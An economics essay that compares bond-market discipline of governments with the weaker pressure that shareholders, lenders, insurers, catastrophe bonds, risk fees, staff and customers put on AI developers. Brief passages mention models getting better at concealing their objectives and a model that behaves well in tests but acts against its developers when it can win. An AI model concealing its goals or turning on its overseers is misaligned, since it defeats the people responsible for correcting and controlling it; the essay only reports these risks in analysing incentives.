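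The study covers 38 states from 1981 to 1990. States that face high interest rates for reasons other than their debt tend to borrow less, so a simple comparison of debts and yields would make heavy borrowing look cheaper than it is. The economists therefore used only the differences in debt that they could predict from factors such as population growth, household size and the shares of children and pensioners. They assumed that these factors affect how much a state wants to borrow but do not otherwise affect its risk of default.

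At the average level of debt, an increase in debt equal to 1% of a state's annual output raised its yield by about 0.23 percentage points. For a state with debt one standard deviation above the average, the same increase raised the yield by about 0.38 points. In the model, lenders would refuse further credit once debt reached 8.7% of output, somewhat above the highest level in the sample, 7.1%. Supporters of market discipline hope for this pattern, in which borrowing costs rise gently at first, then steeply, until lenders refuse.

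The estimate is fragile, though. Its margin of error puts it anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.43 points. Without the adjustment for states' own responses, the effect shrinks to 0.04 points and no longer increases as debt grows. The adjustment is sensible in principle, but a state with many pensioners may well be a worse risk for reasons unrelated to its current debt. Robbins and Simonsen revisited the question in 2012 and found no interest penalty on heavily indebted states.

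Investors seem to notice obligations that official debt figures leave out. *Public Pensions, Political Economy and State Government Borrowing Costs* (Boyer 2018) finds, in preliminary results, that a one-standard-deviation increase in unfunded pension promises, relative to the state's economy, was associated with a 0.18 percentage point increase in the price of insurance against the state's default. The link was strongest where the state constitution protects pensions and the state can't easily escape the promise. A government that moves a liability outside its fiscal rule may therefore still pay more to borrow.

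None of this shows that higher borrowing costs make states borrow less. Bayoumi and his co-authors say they measured the incentive and left states' response to later research.

### Do investors reward fiscal rules?

If lenders worry about excessive borrowing, a government that convincingly commits to limits should pay lower interest rates. Most of the evidence supports this. In the study of American states, those with the strictest constitutional limits on borrowing paid over half a percentage point less than they would have without any. *Rules and risk in the Euro area* (Iara and Wolff, 2014) found that stronger national rules reduced spreads, especially when markets were under stress. A spread is the gap between a government's yield and that of a safe borrower, which in Europe usually means Germany. An earlier version of the paper estimated that countries with weak rules could cut their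 spreads by up to one percentage point by strengthening those rules.

The best recent evidence concerns correction mechanisms. Acalin, Martinez and Roch (2025), in *Fiscal Rules, Robust Correction Mechanisms, and Sovereign Spreads*, found only six countries whose mechanisms commit the government to specific measures in advance: Armenia, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia. Costa Rica, for example, restricts public spending growth more tightly as its debt rises, and once debt exceeds 60% of GDP, it also limits increases in pensions and public salaries. The economists compared each country with a weighted average of similar ones, as Farah-Yacoub and colleagues did for defaults. A year after the legislature approved the rule, the median spread was about 25% lower than in the comparison group. A country paying a premium of three percentage points would save 0.75 points.

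Six countries are a small sample, and the saving fell to around 10% when the economists removed the most heavily weighted country from each comparison group. Costa Rica also had help from the IMF. Its spread fell after the rule passed in 2018, climbed above nine points during the pandemic and later dropped to about two, so the rule can't be the only cause of these movements.

Studies conflict on whether ordinary fiscal rules lower government borrowing costs. *Fiscal Rules and Government Financing Costs*, which covers 53 countries from 1980 to 2016, reports that spreads were 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points lower after a country adopted a rule, mainly in advanced economies. It also found that the benefit went to governments that were already fiscally responsible. Leal (2026), in *New evidence on the macroeconomic, fiscal and political drivers of sovereign bond*, studied 15 euro countries from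 1999 to 2024 and found that the strength of a country's rules had no clear effect once he accounted for its actual debt and budget. Investors may be rewarding a government's caution rather than its rule.

Rules and markets can also reinforce each other. Jonung and Debrun suggest that investors may treat an official procedure against a government as a signal even if nobody expects fines. Earlier research that Acalin and his co-authors review found that spreads were 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points higher for EU countries under an excessive deficit procedure. Those countries had large deficits, so the procedure may account for only part of the gap.

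### Britain's 24-day budget

On 23 September 2022 the British government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, as well as extra borrowing to hold down energy bills, according to City AM's *Truss mini-budget sparked five worst days on UK debt market on record*. Investors sold British government bonds (gilts). Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, later told a parliamentary committee that 30-year yields had risen by 1.3 percentage points in three to four working days. Before that, the largest one-day move since records began in 2000 had been about 0.35 points.

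Part of the rise came from pension funds that had borrowed to hold more gilts under a strategy called liability-driven investment, which is meant to make a fund's assets move in line with the pensions it owes. When gilt prices fell, the funds had to repay loans or supply more collateral, and many raised the cash by selling gilts. Those sales lowered prices further and led to more demands for cash. The BBC's *Risk of £50bn bond sale sparked emergency Bank of England move* reports that the Bank feared a forced sale of £50 billion and promised to buy up to £65 billion of gilts. Cunliffe (2022) told MPs in a letter that Bank staff had designed the purchases overnight. Yields on 30-year gilts fell by more than a percentage point on 28 September, the day of the announcement.

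The Bank's purchases were temporary, and political pressure on the government continued after they ended. On 3 October the government gave up its plan to abolish the top rate of income tax. On 14 October, the last day of the purchases, Prime Minister Liz Truss dismissed her finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng. Three days later his successor reversed most of the tax cuts, 24 days after Kwarteng had announced them. No fiscal rule has ever produced a correction that fast. Truss resigned later that week.

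The fall in gilt prices that frightened the government reflected forced sales by pension funds as well as investors' judgment of its budget. In *Fire sales of safe assets*, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) used records of individual trades to isolate the forced sales, and they attribute roughly half of the fall to them. Between 23 September and 31 October, the funds paid off £33 billion of short-term loans and covered 74% of that, or about £24 billion, by selling gilts, according to Bank Underground's *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024). Many pension schemes had the money to support their funds but couldn't transfer it quickly enough. The government did provoke the first sales and deserved some of the fall in prices, but with different pension arrangements the same budget might have caused a fall about half as large.

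Investors were still quick to react in 2025. On 1 July, Britain's Labour government abandoned most of its planned savings on disability benefits after its own MPs rebelled. The next day its finance minister, Rachel Reeves, cried in Parliament, and the prime minister did not immediately say she would keep her job. Investors apparently feared that a successor would loosen the fiscal rules. Ten-year yields rose by more than 0.15 percentage points in a day, even though the government had not changed a rule or published a new budget. They fell part of the way back after the prime minister backed Reeves.

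That November the government doubled the margin by which it expected to meet its rules, from 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP. *From fiscal rules to fiscal traffic lights* (2026), a report from the IFS, a research institute that studies British public finances, proposes replacing Britain's pass-or-fail rules with a broader set of indicators. Yet it advises the government to wait until after 2029, because investors would probably see any change now as an excuse for the government to borrow more. The report considers British credibility still damaged by the events of 2022. Those events therefore constrain the current government, even though it did not cause them.

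### Too late, then too much

The euro area shows how badly the same mechanism can work. In 1989 the committee planning Europe's monetary union, led by European Commission president Jacques Delors, warned that market pressure might come too late to restrain a government, or so abruptly that it did serious damage. It recommended binding limits on deficits instead. In *Preface*, Bishop (2023) recalls arguing the opposite that year with two colleagues at Salomon Brothers, a bond-trading bank. They said markets would charge a careless government steadily higher interest, provided that money could move freely, lenders had full information and nobody expected a rescue.

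The committee's fears came true one after the other. In 2007 Greece paid only about a quarter of a percentage point more than Germany to borrow for ten years, although its debt was about as large as its economy. Greece's false deficit figures don't fully explain this, since Italy had a similar debt and also paid very little extra. According to Leal's review of earlier research, investors gave debt ratios little attention until the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, and a great deal afterwards. Greece's ten-year yields averaged almost 30% in February 2012, shortly before it defaulted.

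If 30% was a reasonable price for the risk of Greek debt, the earlier quarter of a point was far too low. The eurozone's rescue fund, the ESM, accepts that markets mispriced risk, which weakened governments' incentive to manage their finances well, and that markets under stress can overreact in the other direction. An extra percentage point of interest in 2003 would have helped Greece far more than an extra 25 in 2012.

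Some of the later panic may have created the danger that investors feared. The economists Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji argued in 2013 that euro countries are vulnerable because they borrow in a currency they can't print. Britain can always find pounds to repay a maturing gilt, if necessary from its central bank. Spain can't create euros in the same way, so it can run out of cash simply because lenders expect it to.

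A small calculation shows how both beliefs can come true. Suppose a country owes 100% of GDP, its economy grows by 3% a year, and the largest primary surplus its voters will tolerate is 3% of GDP. If lenders trust it and charge 3%, it can hold its debt steady with no primary surplus at all. If they doubt it and charge 7%, then once it has refinanced its debt at that rate it needs a surplus of

1.07/1.03 − 1 ≈ 3.9% of GDP,

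which is more than it can manage. The country is solvent if lenders think so and insolvent if they don't, without any change in its own behaviour.

Events in 2012 support this account. In July Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Spain's ten-year yields fell from more than 7% to just over 5% by the end of the year, although the ECB never bought a bond under the programme it created to keep the promise. Spain's debts had not shrunk, so its finances alone are unlikely to explain the July yields. But the fall doesn't prove that Spain had been sound, because lenders will also accept a lower rate from a weak borrower if they think someone else will repay them.

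### When somebody else will pay

An expected rescue weakens discipline because it protects the lender as well as the borrower. Some US states let their towns and cities go bankrupt, while others step in to help. Gao et al. (2016) found that local governments borrowed more cheaply in the states that help, and that a default by one did not raise costs for its neighbours. Those states paid more on their own bonds because they had taken on some of the risk. Lenders still charged for the risk, but the state government paid for it instead of the town that overspent.

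Central banks can have a similar effect when they buy large quantities of government bonds. Leal estimates that the ECB's purchases from 2015 weakened the immediate effect of debt on spreads by about a third. Spreads also narrowed during the pandemic, even as governments borrowed heavily. The purchases helped prevent another panic, which was surely worth doing, but they also weakened the warning to governments that were borrowing too much. Leal's estimate covers the decade to 2024, so it may also reflect other changes in how Europe supports its weaker members.

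Bond markets can still impose some discipline on a government that receives help. In the 1980s Canada's federal government shared a great deal of revenue with its provinces, but lenders still charged the weakest provinces up to 0.6 percentage points more than the strongest. Bishop and his colleagues thought concern about credit ratings was one reason almost all the provinces had cut their deficits, but they cited no test of this. The federal government had rescued several provinces in the 1930s, but it let one default in 1936 after the province refused federal supervision of its finances. That one default may have been enough to keep later lenders careful.

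### What the mechanism needs

*Market Discipline* (Lane, 1993) lists four conditions for markets to discipline a borrower: open capital markets, information about the borrower's existing debts, no expectation of a bailout, and a borrower that responds to market signals. Episodes since then suggest slightly different conditions.

Bond markets can discipline a government only if creditors expect to lose their own money if it defaults. Otherwise they have no reason to look closely at its finances, as the eurozone's early years suggest.

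The borrower must also come back for money often, because a government that had already borrowed all it would need for 30 years could ignore its lenders. But too much refinancing at once turns pressure into a crisis. New York City had a lot of very short-term debt when it lost access to credit in 1975. Bishop and his colleagues proposed that governments keep an average maturity of at least five years, to leave time for a correction.

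Lenders' doubts put pressure on a government only when they show up in yields that voters and ministers, as well as traders, can see. A jump in yields reported on the evening news can end a minister's career. But yields can still misstate the risk if the government's accounts are false, as Greece's were.

Finally, the borrower must survive to change course. Truss's successors could raise taxes, and even Greece, after a default and a severe depression, could later repay some of its loans early. But survival doesn't guarantee a change. New York's leaders ignored rising interest rates for years and changed course only when nobody would lend to them.

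Lenders usually charge governments more for debts they can see and expect to be hurt by, and a sudden loss of their confidence can force a government to abandon its budget. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that lenders raise interest rates early, in proportion to the danger, and only for the government at fault. A finance ministry would therefore be foolish to rely on bond markets instead of a fiscal rule.

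Some of the restraint that economists credit to fiscal rules probably comes from creditors. Looking back after three decades, Bishop writes that Europe's finance ministers never enforced their own limits until investors refused to fund several countries. Bishop is partisan, having argued for market discipline all along, but the events in Greece and Britain fit his account well. A regulator who copied the rules without the creditors would therefore copy only part of the system that restrains governments.

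## Does anything in AI do what bond markets do?

Like governments, AI companies depend on investors. They also depend on insurers, customers and staff, and any of these groups could in principle penalize them for taking too much risk. So far, none does so nearly as strongly as bond markets penalize governments. Investors in an AI company keep any profits it makes by moving fast and can lose no more than they put in. Most of the harm from a large disaster would fall on people who have no contract with the company.

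### What the owners can lose

Shareholders have limited liability, so if their company owes more than it has, they lose their shares but nobody can make them pay the rest. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Suppose the company runs a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. That is large but not unheard of, since Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put the health losses from COVID-19 above $10 trillion in the United States alone. The expected loss is

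1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion.

The owners bear at most

1% × $1.75 trillion = $17.5 billion,

and the other $82.5 billion falls on outsiders. Even the $17.5 billion assumes that courts would hold the company responsible and take everything it had.

Suppose the company takes this risk to release its next model sooner, which would make the company 2% more valuable. Its owners gain $35 billion and bear $17.5 billion of expected loss, so a chief executive who served them faithfully would take the risk. Society, however, gains at most $35 billion and loses $100 billion.

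The gap closes for smaller disasters. If the damage would be $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million, and a company of Anthropic's size could pay all of it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were extremely unlikely to be judgment-proof against it, but that many start-ups would be. Anthropic was a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money. It was then worth about $60 billion. By October 2026 it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it could now easily pay the $20 billion.

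Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that other distortions matter more than developers' inability to pay. He expects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would act much the same if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident, because the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence influence them more. That seems right for losses of this size. But even the largest developers could not pay for a $10 trillion loss, and no reserve they could plausibly hold would change that.

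### Why extinction has no price

In the earlier formula for the extra interest *s* that lenders charge a risky government, *P* × (1 + *R* + *s*) = 1 + *R*, the chance of repayment, *P*, appears only on the left, because a safe loan pays out even if the risky borrower fails. Human extinction would stop the safe loan from paying too. The equation then becomes

*P* × (1 + *R* + *s*) = *P* × (1 + *R*),

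and *s* is zero. Lenders charge nothing for the danger because they have nowhere safer to put their money.

An investor who believes that an AI company has a 10% chance of killing everyone has no financial reason to sell its shares and buy government bonds, because both would be worthless to her if it did. She compares them only in the futures where people survive, and in those a fast-moving company may look like an excellent investment.

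A widespread fear of extinction could still affect interest rates across the economy. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that people who expected to die soon would save less, which would push up long-term rates. But people who expected AI to make them rich would also save less, so a regulator who saw rates rise could not easily tell which expectation was responsible. The rise would also be the same for careful AI developers, reckless ones and companies that have nothing to do with AI.

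Forecasting markets have a similar problem, because their prices can't reflect the risk of extinction. People in these markets trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. If a contract on a billion-dollar AI accident next year trades at 4 cents, traders put the chance at about 4%. This could be useful to a regulator, because the price moves as soon as someone with better information trades on it. But a contract on extinction would trade near zero however likely extinction was, since no buyer could collect.

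People who expect advanced AI to kill everyone can still bet on it if they are paid first. The economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects this, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Over about 13 years, that is equivalent to 5.5% a year above inflation. The bet is in effect a loan, so its terms reflect impatience and doubts about repayment as well as beliefs about AI. Also, no forecasting market charges AI developers anything. If the price of a contract on an AI accident doubles, the developer's costs stay the same unless a lender, insurer or regulator responds.

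### Anthropic's stock market listing

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus listing the risks to investors. The list filled 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that it might therefore become less able to measure how well they were aligned.

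Anthropic's IPO filing is franker about risk than Greece ever was with its creditors. But companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits from disappointed shareholders, and a warning doesn't commit them to anything. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. That is to be expected, because the filing is meant to protect people who buy shares. If a disaster would cost the public $10 trillion and the owners $1.75 trillion, only the owners' loss would concern investors.

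Despite the warnings, Anthropic's shares, sold at $83, closed 17% higher on their first day. The next morning they fell about 6% before the market opened. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut*, attributed the fall to scepticism about the economics of AI, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) likewise described weak enthusiasm for the sector. On 24 November the price dropped 13%, to below $76, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) identified no clear cause. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price. None of these reports attributes a price movement to safety news.

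Two weeks of trading is weak evidence about whether investors mark Anthropic down for safety failures. Anthropic had disclosed its security incidents before the listing, so any discount for them was already in the offer price and can't be observed. A fair test would need an unexpected safety failure at Anthropic on a day with no other important news.

Even then the price would be hard to interpret. A government's lenders do not share in its successes, so they demand a higher yield when the danger rises. A share price reflects both danger and profit. If faster development adds 2% to a company's value and one percentage point to the chance of its destruction, its shares should rise by about 1% despite the added danger.

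Some shareholders have more at stake than the earlier calculation suggests. In a $10 trillion disaster, a pension fund that owns a slice of the whole economy would lose heavily on its other investments, so it should want AI companies to be more careful than an investor with only Anthropic shares would. But it has little power to make them more careful. Mowshowitz points out that the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special class of shares, possibly for decades. Outside shareholders can sell, but a company with more than $100 billion on hand can withstand a low share price for some time.

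### Lenders to data centres

Lenders look more promising, because a bank that finances a data centre is in much the same position as a government's bondholders. The sums are large. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

Such a lender mostly fears an idle data centre. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's customers can cut their usage quickly, while some of its computing contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. If Anthropic missed certain obligations, it could trigger defaults on others and have to repay debts early. To a creditor, a safety pause that left chips idle would look just like a collapse in sales. Lenders could therefore press a company to keep going just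 when a regulator wanted it to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and say that the capital already committed prevents the companies from slowing down.

Suppose a lender did charge for catastrophic risk. It has lent $100 billion to a developer with a 1% annual chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and do $10 trillion of damage, but leave the financial system intact. If the safe rate is 4%, the lender needs an extra 1.05 percentage points of interest, or about $1 billion a year, to cover the expected loss on its own loan. That excludes the $100 billion of expected annual harm to everyone else, so the developer pays only about 1% of the expected cost of the disaster.

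Greece's creditors charged it for its debt, which the fiscal rule was meant to limit, though not for the unemployment that followed its crisis. An AI company's debt is not a measure of the hazard it creates. A reckless developer with rich owners may owe nothing, while a careful one owes hundreds of billions for computing power.

Collateral weakens the signal further. If one developer fails, its creditors can lease the building and the chips to a rival. They would lose heavily only if an accident drove customers away from AI in general. Creditors therefore share an interest in the safety of the whole industry, but have no strong reason to charge the most dangerous developer more than the others.

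### Insurers are backing away

A liability insurer pays for harm that its customer does to other people, so up to the limit of the policy, it has a reason to care about the losses that shareholders and lenders can ignore.

Some insurers cover AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It reports that since 2018 Munich Re has insured companies against gradual decline in a model's performance, and that parts of the Lloyd's market in London advertise cover for false statements by AI. Other insurers are moving to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has published exclusions for generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own. Many older policies don't mention AI, so neither the insurer nor the customer will know whether it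 is covered until somebody claims. The paper relies on public statements rather than signed contracts, and treats its count of covered threats as an upper bound.

Insurers particularly fear having to pay many claims at once. A fire insurer can survive because houses mostly burn down separately. Three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week. Anthropic admits in its prospectus, which Nolan quotes, that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic incident. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

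Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can yet even list the possible disasters, let alone give each a probability. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each, with both repeating the exercise as they learn. There is a precedent in terrorism insurance, where the US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The method could give an insurer a first price for, say, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. That price would still be a guess, but a better one than a price based on the absence of such attacks so far.

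### A narrow mandate and a mutual

Insurance can make harm more likely, because a company has less reason to prevent accidents when its insurer pays for them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting the companies they insure, charging careless ones more, refusing to cover them or paying for safety research. Insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. In a 2025 analysis, Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophic accidents that hurt bystanders. Unlike customers, bystanders can't punish a bad product by buying another.

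He doubts that insurers will offer enough of this cover unless governments require it, and he compares two ways to require it. A broad mandate would make many developers and users of AI carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. The public would gain almost nothing from this, because insurers would exclude the worst disasters, compete on price and wait to see what claims came in, and the biggest companies would insure themselves through captives (subsidiaries that insure only their parents).

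Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer other than its own captive. The policy could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or assistance with biological and chemical weapons. Trout thinks, from his conversations with insurers, that a few might offer some hundreds of millions of dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05–0.5% for a typical cyber policy. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

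The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, it would make the insurance industry cover them jointly, at a higher price. The American nuclear industry has both a mutual and joint coverage from insurers. By law, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from a reactor accident, and all the reactor owners together pay the next $13 billion, with the government behind them. Each owner therefore has money at stake in how its competitors run their reactors.

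An AI mutual could act more like a government's creditors than anything the industry has now. Its members would understand the technology, would lose money if one of them caused a disaster, and could refuse to cover a company that took too many risks. If the law required cover, a developer that was refused it could not lawfully operate. The threat of refusal would matter far more than the premium. At 10% of $2 billion, the premium would be $200 million a year, which is small beside the $35 billion from the faster release in the earlier example. But members would have to show their secrets to rivals, and if they all wanted to move fast, they might agree to keep the requirements light.

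The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff object that even in cybersecurity, insurers have struggled to price the technical risk of individual companies. Trout replies that an insurer can still require specific precautions and charge by the scale of a company's operations. Charging by scale would discourage dangerous activity, but a careful company would pay the same as a careless one of the same size. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and would benefit from a mandate, but it did not fund the research, and his conclusions about the limits of insurance do little to promote the product.

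### Catastrophe bonds

The buyer of a catastrophe bond earns a good rate of interest in ordinary years and loses some or all of her money if a specified disaster happens. Like a government's creditor, she has nothing to gain from the borrower's risk-taking. Insurers already use these bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026) gives a detailed plan for applying them to AI.

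A developer would set up a separate legal entity to issue the bond. The entity would hold investors' money in safe assets as collateral, so that it would be available to victims even if the developer went bankrupt. The developer would pay investors a yearly coupon. If the bond matured without a catastrophe, investors would get their money back. Otherwise, some or all of it would go towards paying for the damage.

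The contract has to define a trigger, the event that releases the money. A court award against the developer would be an accurate trigger but might take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set limit, would be a faster trigger but might not be a real catastrophe. A third option is total AI losses across the industry, which avoids disputes over whose model was responsible but makes careful developers help pay for losses caused by careless ones. Under the proposed plan, a measurable event would move the money into escrow, and a court ruling would then release it.

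To reward caution, an independent body would score each developer on a Catastrophic Risk Index based on audits of its safety practices. Developers with worse scores would pay a higher coupon, much as governments with worse credit ratings pay more to borrow.

For the price, the plan assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. Because the risk is so uncertain, they would also want an extra payment of four to six times the expected loss:

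2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support between about $350 million and $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers suggests that regulation and growing confidence could raise this to $3–5 billion within years. Here is how the amounts compare with the $10 trillion disaster:

| Source of money | Amount | Share of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
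| First catastrophe bonds | $350–500 million | At most 0.005% |
| Trout's minimum cover for one developer | $2 billion | 0.02% |
| Catastrophe bonds after growth | $3–5 billion | At most 0.05% |
| Most that insurers could cover for one company | About $20 billion | 0.2% |
| Everything Anthropic's shareholders own in it | $1.75 trillion | 17.5% |

The first bonds would not even cover a disaster at the $1 billion threshold in California's law. They would also do little to change behaviour. For $100 million of cover, a developer charged 14% because of a bad score would pay $4 million a year more than one charged 10%, which is a small sum for a company that expects to earn billions from an earlier release.

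Trout and colleagues are sceptical for other reasons. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Outside investors also know much less about a model than its developer, so someone would still have to assess it, which is expensive. The bond's price would then mostly reflect the assessor's score. METR had far more access to Anthropic's evidence than any hedge fund is likely to get, and still could not be confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

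AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might, but investors also avoid bonds they find hard to understand. A payout would probably coincide with a crash in technology shares, which makes the bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds. AI Frontiers suggests that buyers could also bet against those shares.

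A related design from 2026, the AI risk bond, lets each developer write its own trigger before the sale. Auditors rate the developer and investors set the yield. Suppose a safe investment pays 4% and investors care only about their average return. If better audits lower their estimate of the chance of a payout from 5% to 2%, the yield they require falls from about 9.5% to 6.1%. This gives developers a good incentive to disclose if the audits are accurate. The bond is meant for failures of today's systems and does not cover human extinction.

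Letting the developer define the trigger seems a mistake. Investors lose money only when the trigger fires, so they should prefer a narrow one that almost never does and accept a lower yield for it, rather than demand a higher yield as supporters of the design expect. Victims need a broader trigger, so someone other than the developer and the investors has to decide what counts as a disaster.

With that corrected, bonds and insurance could do good for disasters that cause up to a few billion dollars in damage. Victims would get paid. Developers would have to accept audits before anyone would take on their risk, and a company that no insurer would cover would face questions about why. Trout and AI Frontiers both hope that the same precautions would also make the worst disasters less likely. This is plausible for some precautions, such as preventing the theft of a model, but less plausible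 for precautions against a model that behaves well during years of small tests and acts against its developers only when it can win.

### Charging before the disaster

If nobody can collect from AI developers after the worst disasters, governments could charge them beforehand. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government promise to cover AI disasters and charge developers a fee for every training run above a certain size. The fee, in effect a tax on risk, would rise with the computing power used and the estimated danger. The promise would be worthless after human extinction, as Trout acknowledges, but the developer would already have paid.

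The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including some who work for the developers. The government would encourage honesty with a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer, and those whose answers are more common than people predicted earn more. In theory, honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who expects most of the others to be honest. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so the government could leave out that developer's answer when setting its fee. Some of the money would go to safety research.

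For a 1% chance of $10 trillion in damage, the fee would be $100 billion. The company in the earlier example would decide against an early release, because the fee exceeds the $35 billion it stood to gain. None of the market tools gives it enough reason to wait.

The fee still depends on someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose experts disagree eightfold, as the forecasters and AI specialists in the 2022 tournament did, with one group putting the risk at 1% and the other at 0.125%. Under the lower estimate, the fee falls to $12.5 billion and the company goes ahead. The survey rewards experts for answering honestly, but their honest estimates can still be wrong.

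A fee that covered the risk of extinction would also amount to a ban, because no company could pay it. Even at $1 million for each of 8 billion lives, the fee for a 1% chance of extinction would be $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year.

### Staff and customers

Amodei believes that competition can reward safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company adopts a responsible practice, talented people join because of it, and rivals copy it to compete. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of such a practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers, and accepts that a race to the bottom is also very real.

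Staff have some advantages over investors as judges of risk. They see evidence that outsiders don't, they can leave at short notice, and extinction would kill them too, which gives them a stake in preventing it that no bond can provide. But many also own shares, and those who leave tend to be the most worried. A cautious researcher who resigns leaves the company with one fewer person arguing for caution, whereas creditors who abandon a government leave it with less money to overspend. Rosenbacke and colleagues give two recent examples from Anthropic. Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

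Customers can punish restraint as well as reward it. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases. Most customers will drop a model that leaks their data, but few have any reason to drop one that slightly raises the chance of an AI takeover, since dropping it would do almost nothing to protect them.

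Rosenbacke and colleagues take the opposite view from Amodei and write that investors "have priced speed, not risk". They offer no measurement, and a high share price doesn't show how much investors have discounted it for risk. Amodei's evidence is also weak, because it consists of his own recollections and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

The companies' own statements support the pessimists. Anthropic warned investors that extra safety testing could weaken its competitive position, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) notes. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. In September the leaders of the largest laboratories said publicly that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. If staff and customers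 rewarded caution strongly enough, a company would gain by slowing down first and would not need to wait for the others.

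## When may the limit be broken, if the excess cannot be made up?

A company that will slow down only if its rivals do is asking for an exception to any limit on its risk. Fiscal rules have exceptions too, for good reasons, but those reasons depend on the government being able to pay down the extra borrowing later.

### Why governments borrow more in an emergency

In a war, a recession or a natural disaster, a government has to spend more, often just as its tax revenue falls. A fiscal rule without exceptions would make it raise taxes or cut services when either would do more harm than usual.

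In 1979 the economist Robert Barro set out the general argument for borrowing, which is that it spreads the cost of a terrible year over many ordinary ones. This reduces the total harm because taxes discourage work and investment, and the harm grows roughly with the square of the tax rate. Suppose an emergency costs 10% of GDP and, for simplicity, the country has no other taxes. A government that pays at once with a 10% tax does 10² = 100 units of harm. If it borrows the money and repays it with a 0.5% tax for 20 years, the harm is 20 × 0.5² = 5 units, ignoring interest.

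A good escape clause lets a government break the limit without giving it an excuse to do so in every disappointing year. The clause needs a trigger that is rare and easy to check, someone other than the finance minister to confirm that it has been met, a time limit, and a path back to the rule.

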